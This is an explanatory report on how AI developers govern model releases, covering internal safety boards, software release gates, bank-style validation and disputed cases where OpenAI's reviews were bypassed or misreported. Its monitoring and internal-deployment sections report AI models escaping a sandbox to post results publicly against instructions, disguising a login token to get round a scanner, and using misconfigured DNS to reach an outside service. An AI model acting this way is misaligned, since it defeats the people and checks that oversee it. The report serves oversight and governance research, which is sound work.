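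OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the committee a further, weaker role in changes to the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group, several named executives or the wider executive leadership may propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI then presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days. Oversight is less than a right of approval, so a change might not require the committee's vote.

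The same document divides legal responsibility by region. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law for models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. If the Irish directors thought a model was too dangerous for Europe, they would have a legal reason to object. The framework does not explain how they would stop the release, or what would happen if leadership in San Francisco disagreed.

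### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety policy, gave a named reviewer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. Under the May 2025 version, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, collected comments from internal experts, and sent the reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. Those two made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

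The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. If approval required both signatures, the officer had a veto. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder can probably oppose the chief executive more safely than a middle manager can. A co-founder who leads the company's research also has strong reasons to want its models released, so the arrangement made the reviewer more influential but somewhat less independent.

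In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version, which puts more weight on regular public risk reports and less on fixed conditions that the company must meet before going ahead.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence who oversees the chief executive, but its trustees do not vote on model releases. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would gain the right to elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and so could undo the arrangement. Anthropic included this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

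### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a binding internal review. Under the February 2025 version, if a model reached a critical capability level, the company could make it generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. The framework named three bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In September 2025 the company extended the reviews to some large internal deployments.

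On paper, a council can stop a release by rejecting the safety case. But Google's own people sit on these councils. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Executives on a council may have the standing to refuse a launch, but they also share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision with senior management. Staff assess the model before and after safeguards and submit a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve it, which separates the decision somewhat from the product team. Microsoft also committed to pausing development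 and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

IBM's AI Ethics Board covers a wider range of work. IBM describes it as a central process for governance, review and decision-making on the company's ethics policies, research, products and services. Employees in the business units, called focal points, identify concerns, handle the simpler cases and send harder ones to the board. This gives the board early access to projects, including customer contracts that would never reach a capability threshold. A committee of senior leaders oversees the system. As with the other internal bodies, the board's authority comes from senior management.

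### Why an internal board rarely binds the company in law

A company can order its staff not to ship a model without an ethics board's approval. Engineers will normally obey, and a manager who ignores the rule may lose their job, so in practice the ethics board's decision is binding. The difficulty comes when the chief executive or the directors no longer want to follow it.

An internal board is usually not a legal person, so it cannot sue the company for breaking its own rule. The company can also change the rule. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the directors manage the business or supervise those who do. They can hand some of their powers to a committee of directors, as OpenAI's board has done, but calling a group of employees or outside ethicists a board does not make it such a committee. The directors can usually take back any power they delegate.

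A company can make a review harder to ignore by signing a contract with an outside board, which gives the board a legal existence and something to enforce. Since August 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will get the consent of a specified person or body before taking certain actions. A safety trust that owned shares could use such a promise to secure a say over releases. But contracts expire, and a court might award money when the board wanted to keep the model off the market. Damages would also be hard to calculate, because most of the people the model might harm would not be parties to the contract.

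A trust can protect a board's funding or give independent people the right to choose directors. This makes it harder for management to cut the reviewers' funding or replace them all at once. A rule in the company's charter is more durable than an internal policy because the directors normally need a shareholder vote to amend it. None of these protections helps if the body that holds the power learns of a problem too late.

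Legal authority can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's directors had the undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days. Directors who want to stop a release may also need employees and investors to accept their decision.

### Why Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company

Meta's Oversight Board combines most of these devices. Meta wrote the board's charter in 2019 and set up an independent trust, initially with $130 million, to fund it through a separate company. Meta must comply with the board's rulings to restore or remove a Facebook post unless doing so could break the law. The trustees formally appoint members and may remove them for breaching the code of conduct, but not for how they vote.

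The board's binding power covers only the posts it reviews and, where feasible, identical posts in the same context. Its broader policy recommendations are advisory, although Meta has to respond to them publicly. In February 2024, for example, the board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden but criticised the company's rule on manipulated media as incoherent. Meta announced broader labelling of AI-generated content that April. The board had influenced how Meta treats the output of AI models, but it had no say over which models Meta releases.

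The difference is partly historical, since Meta created the board to hear appeals about content. Giving up control over a post is also much easier than giving up control over a model release. The board can see the post and read the rule. A mistaken ruling usually does Meta little harm, and the company can carry out the board's decision within days. A ruling on a model would require confidential test results and specialist knowledge, and it could delay a product on which the company had spent billions of dollars. Meta's example shows that a company can bind itself to an outside board, but it is much weaker evidence that one would do so for a major release.

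### Advisory or binding

The best argument for an advisory board is that one identifiable person remains responsible. If a committee can veto a release, an executive may blame the committee for approving a model that later causes harm, while each member blames the others. An executive who rejects a board's advice has no such excuse, provided someone keeps a record.

Speed matters too, since it would have been foolish to make OpenAI's staff wait for a board quorum before rolling back GPT-4o. The people who build a model also tend to know more about it than a board does, and they may speak more openly to advisers who cannot cancel their project.

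These are good reasons not to give a board control over every technical decision, but weaker reasons to deny it any power to stop a release. Advice is easiest to ignore when following it would be expensive, for instance when a competitor has just launched a better model. If a company binds itself in advance, its employees, customers and competitors have more reason to believe its commitment. Reviewers also no longer have to win an argument with the person who controls their jobs.

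A board with binding authority may block too many releases if its reviewers expect blame for harmful ones but no credit for useful ones. Management can weaken such a board by appointing agreeable members, though the board would still look powerful from outside. Product teams might split a large change into small updates so that each stays below the threshold for review.

One reason to give reviewers a limited veto is that a mistaken release can be harder to undo than a mistaken delay. If a board wrongly delays a model, users lose its benefits for a while and the company loses money, but the company can still release it later. A company that wrongly publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. A model that runs only on the company's servers is easier to withdraw, but withdrawing it does not undo harm already done.

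An ethics board could have the power to hold a release for a fixed period, with the directors able to lift the hold in writing. The directors would remain responsible for the decision but would find it harder to disregard a warning. Rollbacks and emergency safety fixes would not need the board's approval. A hold of a few days might be too short to run a laboratory study, while one of several months could amount to a permanent veto in a fast-moving market.

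### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long faced a similar problem, because they use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to keep in reserve, and a faulty model can cause large losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US banking regulators, issued guidance on controlling this risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

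Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on three things. Reviewers needed incentives to find faults, which usually meant separation from the model's developers and pay that did not reward approval. They needed the technical competence to understand the model. They also needed influence, which came from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would do well on competence and probably on standing, since its members are company leaders. It would do less well on separation, because the executive who makes the release decision appoints them. An outside council of academics could be independent and expert but unable to change anything.

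Under the 2011 guidance, validators, the staff who check a bank's models, were also supposed to have authority to challenge developers and take unresolved problems to more senior people. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed. A bank could make temporary exceptions to the usual validation, but with deadlines and limits on the model's use. An AI developer could treat overrides the same way, so that permission to release a model despite an objection would expire unless someone renewed it.

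The comparison has limits. A bank can often test a credit model against years of past loans, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks that used a new frontier model. Bank examiners also visit regularly and can press management to correct weaknesses, which gives validators outside support. Without that support, an AI developer could copy the titles and procedures of bank validation and still ignore its reviewers.

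### Decision rights compared

In the table, "ordinary authority" means the general power of directors over executives, and of executives over internal staff. Dates show which version of a company's policy the row describes.

| Organisation | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 framework and October 2025 terms) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group |
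| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Directors, by ordinary authority | Anthropic designates the officer from its staff; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | Senior management or directors, by ordinary authority | Management, by ordinary authority |
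| Microsoft (February 2025 framework) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Directors, by ordinary authority | Management, by ordinary authority |
| IBM | Focal points in the business units | AI Ethics Board, for cases sent to it | Senior management, by ordinary authority | Management, by ordinary authority |
| Meta's Oversight Board (content only) | Users and Meta refer cases | A panel of board members | Meta cannot, unless compliance could break the law | Trustees formally appoint members |

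## How a review decision is built into the release process

A committee can refuse a release and the model can still ship, because the people who load models onto servers are rarely on the committee. A release gate links the committee's decision to deployment by adding a step to the release process that a model cannot pass until stated conditions are met.

Under the approach OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. According to the 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

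AI developers publish little about the software that could enforce such a review. But other software companies have used release gates for years, and a gate for AI models can work much the same way.

### From a frozen model to a release

1. Engineers freeze the release candidate and compute its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single parameter gives a different one. The engineers hash the model's parameters, standing instructions, filters, settings and serving software, list the results in one file, called a manifest, and hash that too. The last hash identifies the whole combination.
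2. The review team runs the agreed evaluations on that version and stores the hash with every result. If it also tests a variant that rarely refuses requests, it records both hashes and how the variants are related. Anyone who reads the results can then tell whether the team tested the version that shipped, which was in dispute at OpenAI in 2025.
3. The model owner, who answers for the model's technical quality, opens a review request. It contains the hash, the test results, the intended users, the tools the model can use and any known problems.
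4. The ethics board, or whoever has the authority, approves the request, refuses it or sets conditions. Conditions work best if software can check them. A deployment system can enforce "no more than 5% of users before 1 March", but it can do nothing with "proceed carefully".
5. Before starting the model, the deployment system recomputes the hash and looks for a valid approval. If it finds none, it does not start the model. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization already does this for ordinary software: customers can require signatures from trusted parties before their servers will run a program.
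6. Release engineers widen access in stages, within the limits of the approval. Microsoft first offered Copilot Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June, after collecting feedback and checking the safeguards in real use.
7. If monitoring crosses a limit that the company set before launch, the rollout stops and the review reopens.

### When monitoring reopens a decision

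*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a decision of this kind that the company reopened that year. OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly.

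In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running. Its output openly described this as a way to get round the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

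The case shows why limited access is useful, since a wider deployment would have given the model more chances to do damage before anyone noticed. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards were good enough, because the replay was small and OpenAI gave no detection rate.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for the pause and for describing it in detail. But thezvi also objected that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem for a planned deployment. A written monitoring limit would partly answer this objection, because staff would have to reopen the review even if the behaviour was not yet getting in anyone's way.

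### Three ways to connect a decision to a release

The simplest method is a meeting whose result someone passes on verbally or by email. Anyone with permission to deploy the model can override the decision, perhaps by accident if they never saw the message. The company may have minutes, an email and a deployment log, but nothing connecting them to the same version of the model. This can be adequate for five people in one room, but it works poorly for a company with several release teams.

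A launch checklist with a required approval is harder to overlook. But the launch manager can still tick the box based on a conversation, and a senior manager can usually waive the item. The form records a name and a time, but it may not identify which version was approved. For example, the approval may refer to "the March model" when engineers built three versions that month.

Much of Microsoft's published process resembles a checklist, well supported by central software tools that track and document the assessments. In its case study of the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, Microsoft says assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint. It does not say whether the deployment system would have blocked either model's release if a review had been missing.

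A gate enforced by software can require approval from two parties, one responsible for the model and one for the review, so that neither can release the model alone. People who administer the servers or can edit the gate's rules may still be able to override it, so changes to the rules need two approvals as well. Google's Binary Authorization has an emergency option called "breakglass", which lets a user deploy a program that the policy would otherwise block and records the event in an audit log. A software gate records a hash, who gave approval, the times and any override. It can also record failed attempts to release an unapproved model, which would probably leave no trace under the other two methods.

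A release check also needs to be in the infrastructure that runs the models. If engineers put it only in the usual launch script, someone can avoid it by starting the model another way. OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, operates in that infrastructure, so it does not depend on each researcher's program having its own off switch. 日本時事新聞 reports that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The delay occurs because servers temporarily store the result of their last permission check, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, research jobs with frontier models stop as well.

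Requiring a second approval may add little if both approvers report to an executive who is determined to launch. Software also enforces a careless approval as reliably as a careful one. A company that lets AI agents run its release process has to keep those agents from accessing the approval credentials, since one OpenAI model has worked around a scanner for login tokens.

### Who does what

Lu and colleagues distinguish management teams from development teams. Management teams include directors, executives and managers for areas such as law and privacy, and development teams include product managers, developers, testers and operators. For a release gate, the development team must be divided further, so that the testers are separate from the people who build the model.

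| Role | Work before release | Power at the gate | Cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | Freezes the candidate, computes the hash and prepares the rollout and rollback | Starts each approved stage; can stop the rollout at any time | Release a version without a valid approval |
| Model owner | Chooses the candidate, opens the review request and reports known faults | Gives engineering sign-off, the first approval | Change the model or its uses under an existing approval |
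| Review team | Runs the evaluations and decides how much re-review a change needs | Confirms that the results belong to this hash | Approve the release |
| Ethics board | Considers possible harms and proposes conditions | Gives the second approval if its decisions are binding; otherwise files a recommendation | Waive engineering sign-off |
| Executive | Considers the recommendation and the residual risk | Gives the second approval if the board is advisory; can sign an override with reasons and an expiry date | Remove an objection from the record |

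If the board is advisory, the gate could require the board's recommendation to be on file before the executive's approval takes effect. The executive could still reject the advice, but could not release the model without receiving it. This would be stricter than OpenAI's framework, which lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

### An invented example

Suppose that an invented company wants to release a chatbot for a chain of shops. Its limit for harmful answers is 0.2%. The review team sends the candidate 10,000 test prompts and finds 12 harmful answers:

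12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

The measured rate of 0.12%, at which the model seems to pass comfortably, is only an estimate of the true rate, because a different set of 10,000 prompts would probably have given a different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Here, the exact binomial method gives a two-sided interval from about 0.06% to 0.21%.

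The result now depends on which rule the company applies:

| Figure compared with the 0.2% limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.12% | Pass |
| Upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval | 0.19% | Pass |
| Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 0.21% | Fail |

A statistician could defend either interval, so someone who had already seen the 12 harmful answers could pick the method that gave the result they wanted. The company therefore has to set the rule before the test.

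Under the two-sided rule, the model can give at most 11 harmful answers. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.2% would pass only about 2% of the time. If the rule used the point estimate and allowed 20 harmful answers, the same model would pass more than half the time. But the stricter rule would also fail a model with a true rate of 0.12%, well within the limit, slightly more than half the time. A larger test makes such failures less likely. With 24 harmful answers in 20,000, the estimate is still 0.12%, but the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.18%. The company also has to choose the larger number of prompts in advance, because testers who keep adding prompts until a model passes will let through more bad models.

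The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts. It does not account for errors that arise if customers ask very different questions, or if the people or software grading the answers miss harmful ones.

The company had chosen the two-sided rule, so the gate stays closed. Engineers improve the chatbot's output filter, which changes the hash because the filter is part of the release candidate. The review team tests the new candidate on fresh prompts and finds six harmful answers. The upper end of the interval is now about 0.13%. On Monday the board approves this candidate for up to 5% of customers.

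Suppose engineers fine-tune an approved model on recent conversations to improve its explanations of the refund policy. This changes the model's hash, so the earlier approval does not cover the new version. The deployment system blocks it and keeps running the approved one. Even a change about refunds needs its own approval, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless.

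A limited re-review is enough here. The review team first compares the two manifests to confirm that only the parameters have changed. It then does the following:

- It repeats the full harmful-answer test on fresh prompts, because fine-tuning could have affected any answer.
- It retries the jailbreaks that worked on earlier versions.
- It tests the refund explanations and checks the new training data for customers' personal details.
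- It keeps the earlier analysis of who will use the chatbot and how it could harm them, along with the rollback plan, since the change does not affect either.

This time the team finds nine harmful answers, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.17%. A board member with delegated authority approves the new hash on the same conditions. If the engineers had also let the chatbot issue refunds, the request would have gone back to the full board, because the chatbot's mistakes could then cost the company or its customers money.

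During the first stage, staff check 5,000 real answers and find 15 harmful ones, or 0.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17% to 0.49%, so the true rate could still be under the limit. But the company had decided to reopen a review whenever the point estimate from monitoring exceeded 0.2%. It makes sense for the company to set a stricter test for starting a release than for pausing one, because a needless pause would hurt it much less than continuing to give customers harmful answers.

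### Where the link breaks

A hash can detect changes only in the parts of the system that engineers include in it. When OpenAI first tried to limit the damage from the sycophantic GPT-4o update, staff changed the model's system prompt but not its parameters. A gate that hashed only the parameters would have missed that change. If the hash covers everything, however, even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt cancels the approval, so the company needs rules for which changes can pass with a quick automatic check.

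Some parts of a product change too often to freeze. An assistant that remembers its users stores new information with every conversation. Microsoft's testers look for memory poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a system into remembering false information. A board can approve how the memory works, but only monitoring can catch bad information that enters it later.

New features are another weak point, because an approved model can gain web access or long-term memory without its parameters changing. An approval therefore has to list the tools and uses it covers, and the deployment system has to check the product's configuration against that list. Reviewers may not yet have rules for a new feature. Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to give teams guidance on capabilities such as memory and computer use before formal policy covers them.

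Releasing a model through another product or company creates a similar difficulty, because approval for one setting doesn't show that the model is ready for another. Microsoft offers MAI-Image-2 in its Bing Image Creator and to other developers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Before the Foundry release, staff ran separate evaluations and then added protections, including stricter filters for images involving children. For Bing Image Creator, the product team added automated checks of the finished images and instructions that steer the model towards cautious answers.

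Microsoft controls both of those services. If a partner runs a model on its own servers, the developer's deployment system cannot block anything there. The developer has to rely on a contract that requires the partner to use only approved versions and keep the filters on, and needs some way to check that the partner complies.

### The gate before internal use

A company's own staff may use a model for weeks or months before its public release, and a review held only at release does not cover that use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that it had introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

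OpenAI said in November that before a model leaves its isolated research environment, staff test its alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that some tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that passes can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

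In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but it does not show that either model is safe enough. OpenAI's September statement gives no pass mark and does not specify who may override a failure. The company also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, but this was evidently not enough to block its public release.

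An internal-use gate would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The tests that decide whether staff may use a model can be dangerous too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It warns that a misaligned model inside a company might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage its successor. These risks call for strong isolation during research and a gate during training, such as the safety documentation that OpenAI has proposed.

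OpenAI described a test that a model must pass. Google DeepMind's safety case reviews for some large internal deployments are comparable, but they depend on a governance body's judgement. Microsoft's 2026 report says that agents make guardrails and monitoring more important even during pre-deployment testing, but the releases it describes in detail concern customer access.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule. A developer would have to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could continue training in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking the next round of training because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints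 for testing.

The fixed-wait rule would apply to any model that was above a minimum level of capability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The advantage of a fixed wait is that a manager cannot shorten it to meet a launch date, but it does not ensure that the developer uses the time for good tests. The developer would also be the first to judge whether a model was capable enough to be covered.

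### Urgent fixes

Engineers have good reason to worry about approval gates, because if a model is already harming people, waiting for approval of a fix prolongs the harm. Stricter controls can also delay research. OpenAI said its new security requirements after the Hugging Face breach had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff had to review the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

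A company can avoid much of this problem by letting staff switch off a model or restore a still-approved version without a board's permission. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows that stopping can be slow even without a board. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

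Every fix that puts something new into service needs a check suited to its risk. Under risk-tiered approval, a corrected typing error might need only automatic tests, a stricter filter one reviewer, and new parameters or tools a full review. Even a stricter filter deserves some scrutiny because it can block harmless requests, as happened when Microsoft made the child-safety filter for MAI-Image-1 more sensitive. Microsoft reasonably accepted that for an image generator, but a medical assistant with an oversensitive filter might withhold urgent advice.

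If no approved version is safe, for example because attackers have found a flaw that all of them share, two people on call can approve an emergency release of one hash for perhaps 72 hours. The deployment system withdraws it at the deadline unless the normal reviewers have approved it. In annawang's proposal, the auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint to respond to one specific incident, and a standards or legislative body would later confirm or revoke the permission. Whoever approves an emergency release also needs to decide what happens if it expires. Returning automatically to the old version could bring back the flaw, so it may be safer to restrict the service.

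A team with a launch date may still call an ordinary release an emergency. A company can discourage this by barring new features from emergency releases, limiting how many users each emergency release reaches, and reporting each one to the directors. If half of all releases go through the emergency route, either the normal review is too slow or teams are avoiding it, and the directors need to find out which.

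## Cases where a review was bypassed or overruled

Reviews can fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may not address another. In a bypass, a release goes ahead without the review it needed. In an override, reviewers object but someone with the authority to reject their advice approves the release anyway, which the rules may allow. In a misreport, the people who oversee the company receive a false or incomplete account of a review. A software gate can stop a bypass, but it can't stop an executive who has the right to approve the release despite objections. It also does little to prevent misreporting when directors hear about reviews only from that executive.

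### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's models, so a faulty model could reach the public through either company. The board had to review and approve the most capable models before deployment, so on paper it had more power than OpenAI's present Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The companies have published little about the board's rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much an approved model could change before it needed new approval.

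### The GPT-4 test in India

GPT-4 needed the joint board's approval before public use. In late 2022, months before OpenAI released the model, Microsoft tested it on users in India without that approval. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, the test involved Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that became notorious in February 2023 for declaring its love to a journalist.

Some employees knew about the test, but OpenAI's directors did not. An excerpt from a 2025 book about Sam Altman by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes how they found out. An OpenAI employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the missing approval. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had brought it up in the meeting.

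The breach does not seem to have delayed the launch of the new Bing in February 2023 or OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March. thezvi argues that the effects could still be permanent, because the experiment's results entered the training data of later models. That is plausible for Sydney as a whole, but the public launch produced far more of this material than a limited trial could have.

The evidence for the bypass is good. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that it had run an early version of GPT-4 before the joint board reviewed it. The claim that Altman kept the breach from the directors is less well supported because it rests on what insiders told Hagey.

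### The three GPT-4 enhancements

The joint board also had to approve some additions to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

If the account is right, the joint board's approvals were misreported. That does not necessarily mean the review was bypassed, because nobody has shown that the other two enhancements reached users without approval. The joint board's members knew what they had approved, but the directors had no routine way of seeing those decisions, so Toner had to look for them.

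The discrepancy added to a wider distrust. Toner testified in 2026 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. No published rule required management to tell them beforehand, so not telling them did not breach the review process. But not knowing about a launch would make it hard for directors to ask whether anyone had reviewed the product.

The two published versions of the story about the enhancements, thezvi's and the summary, both rely on Hagey, so they are not independent accounts. Neither company has released the joint board's minutes, which could show what the board had approved by the day Altman spoke, but not whether he meant to mislead the directors or had misunderstood. OpenAI's general answer to its former directors is that an outside law firm examined their dismissal of Altman and did not find that his conduct required it.

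### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer inputs. Part of the dispute is whether it needed the joint board's approval. A company could reasonably argue that an update to an approved model posed little new risk, and thezvi considers the idea of skipping the review "not crazy". The allegation against Altman is about how the company came to consider skipping it.

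Mira Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had told her, then the company's chief technology officer, that its legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported her testimony from a video shown to the jury in May 2026. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, OpenAI's head lawyer denied giving that advice.

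Murati shared her concerns with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. He included the episode in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is the lawyer, Jason Kwon, and the DSB is the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, fearing that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

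In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever was much less certain than he had been in the memo. The screenshots in that section of the memo had all come from Murati. He had never asked Kwon about the matter, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. He had believed at the time that he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realised that he had only second-hand knowledge, which he called "an invitation for further investigation".

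Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released the model without one. But AI Directory, a website that summarised Murati's evidence, reported that she had put it through the safety board anyway. If so, the review was not bypassed, but Altman would still have given a false reason for skipping it, and it would have happened only because a senior colleague did not accept that reason.

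Murati's testimony is the best evidence available, because she took part in the conversation and spoke under oath. Sutskever's memo does little to corroborate it, since she was his source. There is also plenty of testimony about Altman's honesty in general. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* quotes Murati describing her concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed Farrow and Marantz's 16,000-word New Yorker investigation of whether Altman can be trusted. This evidence can affect how much weight to give a denial, but it cannot establish whether a particular model went before a particular board.

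The trial did not settle the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo either. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that directors could not accept a release without the required review, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he answered on the assumption that Molo's version of the facts was correct. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that verdict concerned his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission.

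Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. Musk did have an interest in damaging OpenAI, which is a reason to treat his lawyers' claims carefully. But that interest does not rebut the testimony of Murati, who also testified that Musk had created chaos among OpenAI's executives.

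### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors (Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The joint safety board was only one source of their distrust. They also objected to how he managed senior staff and to his personal ownership of the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which had surprised them. McCauley later testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

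Staff and investors did not accept the decision to remove Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year and was ready to hire them. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Fortune (2024) reported that D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the removal to remain on the new board.

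The directors had made their position harder by saying so little about why they dismissed Altman. According to thezvi, they could not publish their evidence because much of it came from Murati and they wanted to protect her. They did not explain the dismissal even to Murati, whom they had asked to serve as interim chief executive. She began working to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

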